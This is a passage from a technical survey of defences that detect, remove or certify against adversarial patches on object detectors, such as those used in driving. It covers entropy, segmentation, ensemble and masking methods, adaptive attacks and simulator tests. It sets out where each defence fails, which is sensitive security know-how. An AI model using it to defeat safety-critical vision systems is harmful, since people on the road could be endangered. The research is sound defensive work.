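The weight a reflects how cautious the operator wants to be, and b adjusts the threshold to the current image. If the clean windows average 1 bit with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the weights add up to 1.6, the threshold is 1.8 bits. Jedi would then find the patch close up, miss it from further away, and mark the noisy wall by mistake.

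The remaining spots often cover only part of the patch, and some are ordinary edges. Jedi deletes scattered spots and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a small network trained on example masks to fill in the full shape of a patch. The repainting step then covers that shape.

Tarchoun and colleagues chose entropy after comparing 50 × 50-pixel crops of patches and of natural images. The patches had at least about 30% more entropy on average, but the two ranges overlapped. Foliage and crowded streets can be as varied as a patch. Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a smooth pattern with many shades can have high entropy even though its gradients are too gentle for LGS to detect.

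Distance probably weakens this cue quickly. A 10 × 10 pixel patch fills 4% of a 50 × 50 window, so it can hardly change the window's entropy. An oblique view shrinks that share further. Strong blur merges shades and lowers entropy, but slight blur can raise it in a black and white pattern by adding greys along the edges. In low light, the patch loses contrast while noise makes plain surfaces more varied, so the difference in entropy between them shrinks. Again, these are inferences from the formula.

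Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) look for the same busy regions with an edge detector. On photographs that included printed patches, the regions they marked had an IoU of over 88% with the patches. Edges are presumably more sensitive to blur than entropy is, since blur always softens edges.

### A trained segmenter: SAC

SAC learns what patches look like from examples. Its segmenter is a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks pixels above 0.5. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 55,000 images with patches computed against a detector. They then computed new patches to fool the segmenter and trained it on those too. This second stage brought most of the benefit. In one test with attacks aimed at the defence, it raised the detector's AP from 19% to 41%, and SAC's next step, shape completion, raised it to 44%.

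Shape completion fills gaps in the segmenter's mask by assuming that the patch is a square of a known size. It tries every possible position of that square and counts the pixels where the square and the mask disagree. If they disagree on at most a fraction γ of the square's area, it adds the whole square to the final mask. This guarantees that the final mask covers the entire patch, provided the segmenter's errors stay within γ.

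For example, suppose the segmenter misses three of the four pixels in the left-hand column of a 4 × 4 patch and makes no other mistake. The true square disagrees with the mask on 3 of 16 pixels, or 19%. With γ = 25%, SAC accepts only that square and covers the patch exactly. With γ = 40%, it also accepts the square one column to the right, which disagrees on 5 pixels, or 31%, so the final mask erases an extra column. A larger γ tolerates more segmenter mistakes but erases more of what surrounds the patch. SAC starts with a low γ and raises it until some square fits. If none fits at the highest γ, it treats the image as having no patch.

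The guarantee covers only the listed shapes and sizes. For everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues listed squares 25 to 125 pixels wide, so the 10-pixel patch in the earlier example is too small to be covered. An oblique view can also take a patch outside the list by changing its apparent shape. At 60°, a square patch 100 pixels wide appears as a rectangle of 50 × 100 pixels. Even if the segmenter marks this rectangle perfectly, the resulting mask differs from a 100 × 100 square in half of the square's pixels.

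To handle other shapes, SAC combines the segmenter's own mask with the completed one. This worked well on circles, triangles and other shapes pasted into images, but it loses the guarantee. There is no formula for how blur and low light affect the segmenter. It was trained on sharp, digitally inserted patches, so a dim or smeared patch is probably less like its training data.

### A mismatch with the surroundings: PAD

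PAD locates patches without training on them, using two differences between a patch and its surroundings. First, a patch's content is largely unrelated to what is next to it. PAD measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one window of the image reduces uncertainty about its neighbour, averaged over the windows above, below, left and right. Second, a patch differs in image quality, since a pasted patch often has a different compression history from the photograph around it. PAD tests for this by saving the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measuring how much each region changes.

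PAD averages its two heat maps, keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels and removes isolated dots. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines every region in the image without naming it. PAD then blacks out each region if the hot pixels cover more than half of it.

PAD's published formulas do not quite fit its reasoning about mutual information. Unrelated neighbours should have low mutual information, yet the formulas assign more heat to high values. The method may still work because of how mutual information is calculated. If two windows of 16 pixels each have 16 different shades, no pair of shades repeats, and the formula gives 4 bits, the maximum, even if the windows are unrelated. Two plain windows give 0. If PAD runs as its formulas are printed, this cue may be detecting busy texture, much as Jedi does.

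The quality cue is strongest in edited images. When a patch is printed, the camera captures it and the scene around it in one exposure and compresses them together. Jing and colleagues say that the cue may weaken for printed patches, and that mutual information then matters more. A defence may therefore do well in tests on pasted patches partly because it detects a trace of editing that a printed patch would not leave.

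PAD is also prone to erasing too much. Its threshold keeps a fifth of the pixels even when there is no patch, so later steps must discard them. Jing and colleagues found almost no loss of AP on clean images. But when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD often removed the patch and then misclassified people as patches.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PAD on driving images, where people are smaller. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes marked buildings behind pedestrians. A hiding attack counted as successful if at least one person in the image had no overlapping box. PAD raised the attack success rate on two of the four driving datasets, from 38% to 51% and from 43% to 48%, and lowered it on the other two, from 60% to 57% and from 54% to 48%.

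A small patch is probably also harder for SAM to separate from the clothing around it. If SAM outlines the whole jacket and more than half of it is hot, PAD erases the jacket. An oblique view should be less of a problem for PAD than for SAC, because SAM can outline any shape. Blur softens the boundary that SAM needs, while noise in low light weakens the relation between neighbouring parts of the real scene. These are inferences about PAD's separate steps. Zheng and colleagues varied distance, angle and light when they photographed printed patches, but they scored the detector's final output, which does not show how each cue changed.

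### A detector for patches: NAPGuard

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains an object detector with a single class, "patch". The detector outputs a box around each patch it finds, and another program can erase the area inside. The method focuses on natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog with a disruptive pattern worked into it.

During training, the detector is given each image twice, in its original form and sharpened. An extra penalty pushes the network to produce similar features for both versions, so that it relies on details they share. In use, the program first finds broad bright areas by removing fine detail and selecting places well above the image's average brightness. It blurs these areas in the original image to suppress natural content, leaves the rest sharp so that the attack pattern stays visible, and then looks for patches.

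Brightness does not reliably indicate which parts of an image are natural. At night, a patch on a sign lit by headlights may be the brightest thing in view, and the program would then blur the pattern it is meant to find. Camera blur is also likely to affect detection, because it removes the fine detail that training emphasises. Both points are inferences from the formula. An oblique view creates a different problem, because an upright box around a tilted or slanted patch also contains some of the scene.

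There is some direct evidence that distance affects how well a defence locates patches. Cao and colleagues found that NAPGuard's average precision for locating patches was 99% on images like those in its training set, but between 43% and 58% on the four driving datasets. NAPGuard often missed the patch or drew a box that was too small. Unfamiliar scenes may explain part of the drop, since the driving images differed from the training images in more than the size of the people.

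### Rebuilding the image: NutNet and DIFFender

A generative model learns what normal images look like. When it rebuilds an image that contains a patch, it should reproduce the ordinary parts well and the patch badly, so the differences between the original and the copy show where the patch is. For example, if the defence marks any pixel whose brightness changes by more than 30 steps, it will mark a patch pixel that changes from 240 to 150 but not a wall pixel that changes from 120 to 118.

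*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) presents NutNet, a defence in this family designed to stop both hiding and appearing attacks, because most earlier defences worked only against hiding. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet protected the detector best overall, although its masks matched the patches only moderately well, while NAPGuard had the most accurate masks. A defence can apparently stop an attack without finding the patch's exact outline, so a tester should measure how well the detector works with the defence in place as well as how accurate the masks are.

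DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* (2025), the supplement to the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, DIFFender uses one prompt to locate the patch and another to restore the area underneath. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because, according to the supplement, its public code was incomplete, so their scores for it may not match the original's.

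In both methods, a small or blurred patch has less detail for the model to get wrong. If blur changes a patch pixel from 240 to 170 and the model still returns 150, the difference is only 20 and the patch goes undetected. A slanted patch has fewer pixels to compare. Noise in low light could raise the difference everywhere if the model was trained on clean daylight images. Unlike black filling, restoration could lead the model to paint a plausible background where a real sign was. These points are also inferences.

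### Smooth, irregular and natural-looking patterns

LGS has trouble with smooth patterns, and attackers already have a reason to make them. The total variation penalty, which helps a pattern survive distance and blur, also lowers its gradients. Irregular shapes mainly cause trouble for methods that expect a square or a box. Zheng and colleagues found that results on irregular patches varied greatly between defences, partly for this reason and partly because some had been trained on too few shapes.

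Natural-looking patches are a problem for defences trained only on other kinds. In tests by Jing and colleagues, SAC's mask covered at least half of every noise-like patch of the kind it was trained on, but did so for fewer than 2% of patches with five of six natural-looking designs. Jedi should be less affected because it relies on entropy, and Tarchoun and colleagues describe it as robust to such patterns. However, its masks matched only 39% of natural-looking patches in outdoor photographs, compared with 93% of conventional patches indoors. Jedi's two tests differed in both pattern and background, so either could explain the gap.

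Researchers disagree about why defences fail against natural-looking patches. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that the fine detail in these patches resembles the detail around them. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail in five kinds of patch and found little difference between natural-looking ones and the rest. But when they compared image features statistically, the natural-looking patches differed greatly from the others, so they concluded that defences fail because their training data contains too few such patches.

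Training on more varied patches can help a great deal with unfamiliar patterns, but not reliably. On a pattern absent from the new training set, the detector's AP with SAC rose from 4% to 71%. With Ad-YOLO, an older defence that adds a "patch" class to the detector, it rose only from 18% to 22%.

Natural-looking patches are also weaker attacks. In the same study, the undefended detectors still had an AP of 71% to 73% under two natural-looking attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three others. Even a good defence could therefore improve AP only modestly against the natural-looking patches, which makes the defences look worse than they are.

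### Newer methods

Some recent methods detect the patch from the network's response instead of from the pixels. *SpaNN* (2025) uses saliency, a measure of how strongly each region influences the network, and repeats the search at many thresholds. This avoids relying on one threshold for every image and helps it find several patches at once. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and calculates the entropy of the model's confidence. It covers adversarial examples in general, so the method still needs testing on printed patches.

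Other defences change what happens to the suspicious region. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) protects vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small pieces called tokens. It separates out the suspicious tokens and applies random transformations to them. *PatchBlock* (2026) is meant to be light enough for small devices such as smart cameras, where running a large segmentation or diffusion model on every frame may be impractical.

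In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten image classifiers on patches combined with artificial image noise. For one of them, ResNet-18, the average attack success rate rose from 46% with the patch alone to about 78% with noise added. The comparison has no figure for noise without a patch, so noise alone may account for part of the rise. Still, the result suggests that poor light, which can make images noisier, does not always favour the defender. Noise could make a patch harder to find and the model easier to fool.

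## How can the detector itself be made more robust, and what can be guaranteed?

Defences that remove patches leave the detector unchanged, so any pattern they miss still fools it. Adversarial training and randomised ensembles change the detector instead. Certified defences keep an ordinary detector but add checks that make it possible to prove a mathematical guarantee for some objects.

### Adversarial training

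Adversarial training attacks a detector while it is learning. In simplified notation, the aim is:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over allowed δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here θ is the detector's weights, x is a training image, y is the correct set of boxes and δ is a change to the image. L measures the detector's error, so a high value favours the attacker, unlike in the EOT formula. The inner maximum is the error under the worst attack in a permitted set. The outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep that error low.

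For each batch of images, the training program first adjusts the perturbation δ over several steps to raise the detector's error, keeping the weights fixed. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed since the old ones were computed. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, but the trained detector runs at normal speed.

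The result depends on the permitted set. If it contains only patches on stop signs, the detector trains against nothing else. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary YOLO detector with a copy trained on patched stop signs, testing both with patches added digitally to several kinds of object. The table gives the hiding ASR per frame, which here also counts a wrong label or a badly placed box as a success for the attacker.

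| Object and patch | Ordinary detector | Trained on patched stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 73% | 19% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 73% | 48% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91% | 61% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69% | 68% |
| Person, square patch | 59% | 65% |

The training helped a lot with stop signs, somewhat with traffic lights and cars, and not at all with people. Some of the misses may not be caused by the patches, since the comparison has no figures for unpatched objects.

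How well a defence works also depends on the type of pattern. Wu and colleagues tested a semi-transparent pattern covering whole stop signs. At opacities up to 30%, the detector trained on solid patches did worse than AdROD, their own defence, which used no attacks in training. At higher opacities, the pattern distorted the sign so much that every detector performed worse.

### Adding a filter for strong patterns

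*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* combines adversarial training with a filter called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). The main detector is a Faster R-CNN trained in earlier work against faint changes to the whole image, of at most 8 steps per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. Against an attack of that kind, its average precision (AP) for people was 93%, compared with 12% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Against a patch on a T-shirt, which was not included in its training, its AP was 10%, compared with 9% for the ordinary detector.

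ASD looks for strong local contrast. It converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below. For each block it calculates three differences:

left to right = ½(b + d − a − c)

top to bottom = ½(c + d − a − b)

diagonal = ½(a + d − b − c)

The block's strength is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a block with a bright left column of 0.9 and a dark right column of 0.1 has a strength of 0.8. A block of plain jacket with 0.50 and 0.45 in the top row and 0.52 and 0.47 in the bottom row has a strength of about 0.05. ASD averages each block's strength with those of its neighbours and blurs the areas where the average exceeds 0.17, so it would blur a striped patch but not the jacket.

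It then merges each block into a single value and repeats the calculation, which picks up patterns twice as coarse. This procedure is a discrete wavelet transform. Several levels are necessary because stripes 4 pixels wide at close range may be only 1 pixel wide further away. But at the coarser levels, the filter can treat a distant person's outline as a pattern and blur the whole person. ASD therefore makes four versions of the image, using zero to three levels, runs the detector on each and merges the boxes. On a desktop graphics card, this raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

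The filter misses faint patterns, which adversarial training is supposed to handle. The paper supports this combination with a proof that small pixel changes produce only small wavelet differences. However, the argument depends on the converse, that a pattern with small wavelet differences changes the pixels only slightly, which is false. A plain grey board held in front of a black jacket changes every pixel it covers by a large amount, yet has no contrast inside it. So only tests can show whether the combination handles the patterns that pass the filter.

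The tests used three adaptive attacks. The first computed the patch through the filter and the detector together, the second added a penalty for the strengths that ASD measures, and the third restricted the patch to a range of brightness too narrow to trigger the filter. The restricted patch worked best against ASD with an ordinary detector, cutting AP to 59%. The penalty worked best against ASD with the adversarially trained detector, but AP was still 88%.

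The table below gives the AP for people under adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. On clean photographs, AP was 96% in all four set-ups.

| Pattern | No defence | Adversarial training | ASD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a board | 37% | 55% | 59% | 88% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9% | 10% | 60% | 62% |
| Pattern all over the clothes | 0% | 29% | 16% | 70% |
| Camouflage clothes | 0% | 40% | 5% | 55% |

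The two parts work better together, most of all on patterned clothes. The combination averaged 69% over the four attacks, while the best of LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, each joined to the same trained detector, averaged 47%. Two other frequency transforms, which describe the whole image without locating a pattern in it, reached only 55% against the patch on a board, no better than adversarial training alone.

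The results were worse on other detectors. With FCOS, the camouflage clothes cut the combination's AP to 32%. With YOLOv8, AP on clean photographs was only 66% after adversarial training, and LGS did better than ASD against camouflage, at 60% to 53%. All of these tests were digital, with patches pasted into photographs and clothes rendered on computer models of people.

The same paper also ran tests on recorded videos of real people in two printed outfits, one with an all-over pattern and one with camouflage. Each outfit had six videos, showing three actors indoors and outdoors. The tests used 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, or 192 per outfit. The combination scored an AP of 100% on both.

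This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The outfits were designed to fool an undefended detector, so the attack was not adaptive. Adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, which left almost no room for the filter to improve the result, and ASD alone scored 86% and 19%. An AP of 100% shows only that no false alarm outranked a real detection, so some people could still fall below a deployed system's confidence threshold. Frames from the same video are alike, so the 192 frames amount to far fewer than 192 independent trials.

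### Randomised ensembles: AdROD

Adversarial training still produces one fixed detector, which an attacker can copy and use to compute an adversarial pattern. AdROD generates new detectors for every frame from random numbers the attacker does not know, so a pattern has to fool detectors that did not exist when the attacker computed it.

**Generating the weights.** A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Producing every weight of the small YOLO model that AdROD protects would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector has. AdROD instead produces a small correction to each layer it changes:

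new weights = original weights + B × A

B and A are thin matrices. If a layer has 512 × 256 weights, or 131,072 in all, B can be 512 × 4 and A 4 × 256, so the hypernetwork has to produce only 3,072 numbers. Over the whole detector, this cuts the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Training uses ordinary images and adds a penalty when the generated detectors have similar weights.

AdROD also scrambles the image differently for each generated detector. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels inside each block, with a different order for red, green and blue. The random numbers that set a detector's weights also set these orders, so each detector learns to detect objects in images scrambled its own way. The scrambling breaks up the fine detail of a patch differently for each detector.

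In its always-on mode, AdROD-I runs ten detectors on each frame and uses their disagreement to fuse the results. Keeping every box that any detector finds would recover many hidden objects but add many false alarms. Wu and colleagues noticed that detectors tend to disagree about an attacked object and agree about a false alarm. The example below uses invented box confidences and, for brevity, only five detectors.

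| Candidate | Box confidence from each detector | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Patched stop sign | 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.48, 0.07 | 0.037 |
| False alarm on a wall | 0.34, 0.36, 0.33, 0.35, 0.37 | 0.0002 |

AdROD-I keeps boxes with confidence scores of at least 0.5. It keeps a lower-scoring box only if its score passes the usual threshold of 0.3 and the box's variance is among the ten highest in the image. Here it would probably keep the stop sign and drop the false alarm, although both have boxes that score above 0.3. It then merges the result with the original detector's output on the unscrambled image, which restores some objects that the scrambling made hard to see.

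AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and tracks each object, predicting its position and size in the next frame. A real object usually shrinks or passes behind something before it disappears. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors one at a time and stops once it has recovered every missing object. An object must be detected at least once before AdROD-II can notice that it is missing, so a patch that hides a sign from the moment the sign comes into view never triggers the defence. Wu and colleagues suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback.

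An ablation test, which removes parts of the method in turn, shows that the weights and the shuffling work much better together. The test used the SysAdv patch on stop signs and kept every box that any detector found, except in the last row.

| Version | Hiding ASR | AP on clean images, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 73% | 56% |
| Ordinary detector with shuffled input | 83% | 13% |
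| Varied weights only | 61% | 54% |
| Shuffling only, with training | 50% | 48% |
| Both | 20% | 42% |
| Both, fused by disagreement (AdROD-I) | 20% | 54% |

Fusing by disagreement recovered most of the lost accuracy without raising the ASR. Across all the digital patches on stop signs, traffic lights, cars and people, AdROD-I's hiding ASR ranged from 9% to 29%. The detector trained on patched stop signs did slightly better than AdROD-I on stop signs, and SAC did better on traffic lights.

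AdROD-I runs at only 5.4 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, so a car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 m between frames. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames per second when idle, about the same as the plain detector, and averages 13.9 under attack. Both modes also reduced the hiding ASR in outdoor drives.

In two adaptive tests, the attacker knew the defence's design but not the random numbers in use. In one, the attacker generated a set of stand-in detectors and computed a patch to fool them on average. This worked best with a set of two detectors, which raised the hiding ASR against AdROD-I from 20% to 26%. With a set of ten, the ASR was only 15% to 18%.

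Wu and colleagues explain that it is harder to find a single patch that fools a larger number of detectors. But a larger sample of detectors should also give the attacker a better estimate of the average. Patches computed on ten detectors hid the sign from the ordinary detector in only 22% to 33% of frames, compared with over 60% for patches computed on two. The search may have stalled, in which case an attacker with more computing time might do better.

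The other test added a penalty for disagreement to keep the stop sign's variance from standing out. The penalty conflicted with hiding the sign, and the ASR against AdROD-I was below 26% at every penalty setting. Neither test rules out a better attack. AdROD also offers no protection against appearing attacks.

### The masking proof behind ObjectSeeker

A certified defence's guarantee holds against any attack within stated limits. For classifiers, *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the label, from certified recovery, which guarantees the same label as on the clean image.

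*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers a form of recovery for object detectors under hiding attacks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it covers everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. Any line that does not cross the patch produces one image in which the patch is completely covered, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in that image.

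Suppose an image is 12 columns wide, with a stop sign in columns 5 to 10, and a line can be drawn between any two adjacent columns. Suppose also that the detector recognises the sign whenever at least two of the sign's columns are visible. The patch is two columns wide.

| Patch covers columns | Sign columns left of the patch | Sign columns right of the patch | Sign found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
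| 6–7 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 7–8 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 8–9 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 9–10 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

A patch partly or wholly off the sign leaves even more of the sign visible. So the sign is certified against any two-column patch, whatever is printed on the patch. A patch on columns 6 to 9 leaves only one column on each side, so there is no certificate against four-column patches. A successful four-column attack may not exist, but the method cannot rule one out.

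ObjectSeeker must also remove duplicate boxes without letting an attacker exploit that step. It drops a box found on a covered image only if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box of the same class found on the full image. An attacker could create a large misleading box to get a good one dropped, but the misleading box would still have to cover part of the object. If the good box covers 40% of the object and nothing else, the misleading one must cover more than 24% of the object (0.6 × 40%). This still meets the standard certificate, which requires only that some part of the object is inside a box with the right label.

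### What DetectorGuard certifies

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, make a weaker promise: the system either detects part of the object or raises an alert. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are, without naming them. Each of the second network's measurements looks at only a small region of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of them:

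measurements corrupted along one axis ≤ (patch size + region size − 1) ÷ spacing, rounded up

A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most 8 regions along each axis if the regions are 33 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart. DetectorGuard also sets negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can at worst erase the corrupted measurements. Suppose ten measurements indicate a person and an alert needs a cluster of four. If the patch can erase five, the remaining five are enough for the system to either report the person or raise an alert because the second network has detected something that no box matches. If the patch can erase seven, only three remain, which is too few to guarantee an alert, so there is no certificate.

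A car cannot identify the hidden object from an alert. With one detector, DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. At that rate, it would raise about 1.6 false alerts a second on video from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on VOC by certified recall, the share of all objects that have a certificate. They assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" means more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object.

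| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 59% | 33% |
| Close to it | 47% | 25% |
| On it | 18% | 12% |

The last row matters most for stickers and clothing. In that row, ObjectSeeker guarantees detection of fewer than one in five objects, though it reached 23% with a different underlying detector.

Patches on the object are also the hard case in practical tests. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker lowered the hiding ASR of the SysAdv patch on stop signs only from 73% to 65%. The comparison is somewhat harsh because they counted a badly placed box as a miss, while ObjectSeeker guarantees only a box that touches the object. Zheng and colleagues put patches from one attack on people and measured an AP of 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which has no certificate. A certificate therefore does not imply a better score against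 a known attack. It is useful because, for the objects it covers, it also holds against unknown attacks.

ObjectSeeker also took 97 times as long to run as the plain detector in measurements by Wu and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues report 25 frames per second on VOC images, using eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume a single patch. With two patches, a line that removes one may leave the other in view. Xiang and colleagues covered the image with pairs of masks to defend against two patches, each filling 0.5% of the image. On 200 images, certified recall for patches on the object was only 5%. They checked only a small sample of the pairs of positions, because checking them all would have taken too long, so even that figure is not a full guarantee.

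Each certificate also covers only patches below a stated size, although ObjectSeeker runs the same way whatever the patch size. A whole-sign poster or an outfit patterned all over leaves no clean part of the object to detect, so masking cannot certify detection against either.

The proofs allow any pixel values inside the patch, including colours that no printer can produce, but they assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A bright patch could break this assumption by changing the camera's automatic exposure, and video compression can spread a patch's effects into neighbouring pixels.

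### From pixels to metres

The size limit is in pixels, while a printed patch has a fixed size in metres. Every certificate therefore stops applying at some distance:

nearest distance covered = focal length in pixels × patch width ÷ size limit in pixels

In an image of 640 × 640 pixels, a square covering 1% of the area is 64 pixels wide. With the 30° lens from the earlier example, the focal length is about 1,194 pixels, so a patch 30 cm wide reaches the 1% limit at a distance of 1,194 × 0.3 ÷ 64, or 5.6 m. The certificate does not cover the patch at shorter distances.

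The certificate also has a far limit. A 30 cm patch in the centre of a stop sign 75 cm wide leaves a strip of 22.5 cm on each side. If the detector needs a strip at least 12 pixels wide to recognise the sign (an invented figure), masking works only up to 22 m. The certificate can then cover at most the stretch from 22 m to 5.6 m, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in 1.2 seconds. For a patch 60 cm wide, the near limit is 11.2 m and the far limit is 7.5 m, so the certificate covers no distance.

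A tester could bring the near limit closer by allowing larger patches, but Xiang and colleagues found that this lowers certified recall for patches on the object.

### Why a certified frame is not a certified run

A certificate covers every possible pattern on the patch, but only for one image of the scene. Each frame needs its own certificate because in the next frame the sign is larger, the background has moved and the light may have changed, so the detector may no longer recognise the half-covered sign.

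The number of certified frames a run needs depends on the system. If a car with spatial memorisation stores a sign after one detection, a single certified frame at the right moment could defeat a hiding attack. A system that requires several detections in a row would need certificates for all of them.

Even then, the guarantee would apply only to recorded images. To certify an object, both methods need a clean image and the object's true position, which a car on the road doesn't have. A tester can film an approach to an unpatched sign and certify 30 of the 36 frames, but that certification won't cover the different images produced by a later approach.

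Research on classifiers has begun to address this. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that if the usual masking test certifies a clean image, it can never certify a version in which a patch has changed the label. The test requires an image to keep its label whichever part is covered, but covering the patch restores the original label. Their own method can certify some attacked images, with a score of 35% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide, but it labels whole images and does not find objects in them. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence for classifiers, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

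## Can edited images and simulators stand in for real-world tests?

A test on recorded images is useful only if the images resemble what the camera will see in use. Photographing printed patches in every relevant condition is slow and expensive. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed patched cars from above but skipped some combinations of light and movement, partly because of costs such as civil aviation approval. Most testers therefore use at least one of four substitutes.

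| Substitute | What the tester controls | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patches pasted into photographs | Pattern, size and position | Light on the patch, and its look from the side |
| A fixed collection of photographed patches | Only the choice of photographs | Attackers' ability to change the pattern |
| A driving simulator | Pattern, weather, sun, angle and distance | Materials, cameras and the look of real places |
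| A real scene rebuilt in 3D | Pattern, angle, distance and lens | Distant objects and changes of light |

### Pasting patches into photographs

In the simplest version, the tester puts a patch on a drawing of a sign, places the sign on a random background and rotates it slightly. The patch keeps the full brightness and contrast of the computer file, even if the background is a street at dusk.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, fitted patches to real signs instead. They used 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs and worked out the pose and lighting of each sign separately. For the pose, a program traces the sign's outline, finds four reference points and calculates the perspective that maps a flat sign onto them. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected any errors. For the lighting, each pixel of the patch changes as follows:

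rendered pixel = α × patch pixel + β

β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.50 and 0.10, α is 0.40 and β is 0.10. A white patch pixel then drops from 1.0 to 0.50 and a black one rises from 0 to 0.10, so the patch has only 40% of its original contrast. The method uses the same α and β for red, green and blue, so it cannot reproduce the tint of an orange street lamp. Nor can it put a shadow across half the patch.

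To check how realistic the rendered patches looked, the team photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and compared the 44 real patches with rendered ones. The perspective fit placed the patch's corners with about a third less error on average than only moving and resizing the patch. The check covered only appearance, not whether printed and rendered patches fool a detector equally often.

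The team then compared this method with the simple one. The table gives the hiding ASR for Faster R-CNN. Here the ASR also counts signs that get a wrong label, but it leaves out signs that the detector missed without a patch.

| Patch | Ordinary detector, drawn signs | Ordinary detector, real signs | Adversarially trained, drawn signs | Adversarially trained, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | 73% | 39% | 44% | 5% |
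| 25 × 51 cm | 88% | 56% | 77% | 24% |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | Over 99% | 82% | 99% | 54% |

Testing on drawn signs instead of real ones changes the conclusion about the defence. With the smallest patch, adversarial training looks mediocre on drawn signs but excellent on real ones. The types of sign that were easiest to attack as drawings were often not the easiest in photographs, so the drawings did not reliably show which types were most vulnerable.

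Lighting explains much of the gap. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, another detector. Simplifying the perspective had a much smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this more for the smaller patches than for the largest, which still defeated the ordinary detectors on more than 80% of real signs. They describe the largest patch as about the size used in earlier attacks on stop signs. Two features of the test may also make attacks look weaker than they are. First, the attacker had to use the same patch on every sign of a given type. With a separate patch for each sign, the attack success rate of the smallest patch against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5% to 16%. Second, the photographs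 do not show a sign's real size, so the team assumed a standard size for each type. If they took a 61 cm stop sign to be 91 cm wide, a 25 cm patch would cover 28% of its width in the test but 42% on the road.

### Photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (2019) is a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real surroundings, so the printing, light and camera effects are real rather than rendered. The patches are appearing attacks, computed on three detectors for ten classes of object. Liu and colleagues, who developed the SAC defence, later added an exact outline of each patch, so testers can also use the photographs to measure how accurately a defence locates patches.

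The collection has only about 17 photographs per patch, each with its own combination of distance, angle, light and background. If a defence fails on one, a tester cannot change one condition at a time to find out why. The patterns also date from 2019, so a newer detector may resist them even without a defence. The collection cannot test a defence against an adaptive attack, because nobody can recompute a pattern already in a photograph. It also provides little evidence about how well a defence works against hiding attacks.

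### Driving simulators

A simulator lets a tester change the pattern on an object while keeping the view exactly the same. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) loaded patterns from 23 attacks into CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and tested 48 detectors. For each attack they rendered 7,200 images, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, three locations, eight directions, two elevations and five distances. They rendered the same views with unaltered objects and with random noise as controls.

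They define the ASR as the share of detections that the pattern removes:

ASR = 1 − recall with the pattern ÷ recall without it

If recall falls from 90% to 45%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%, because the drop is divided by the original recall. This accounts for objects that the detector misses in fog or at long range even without an adversarial pattern.

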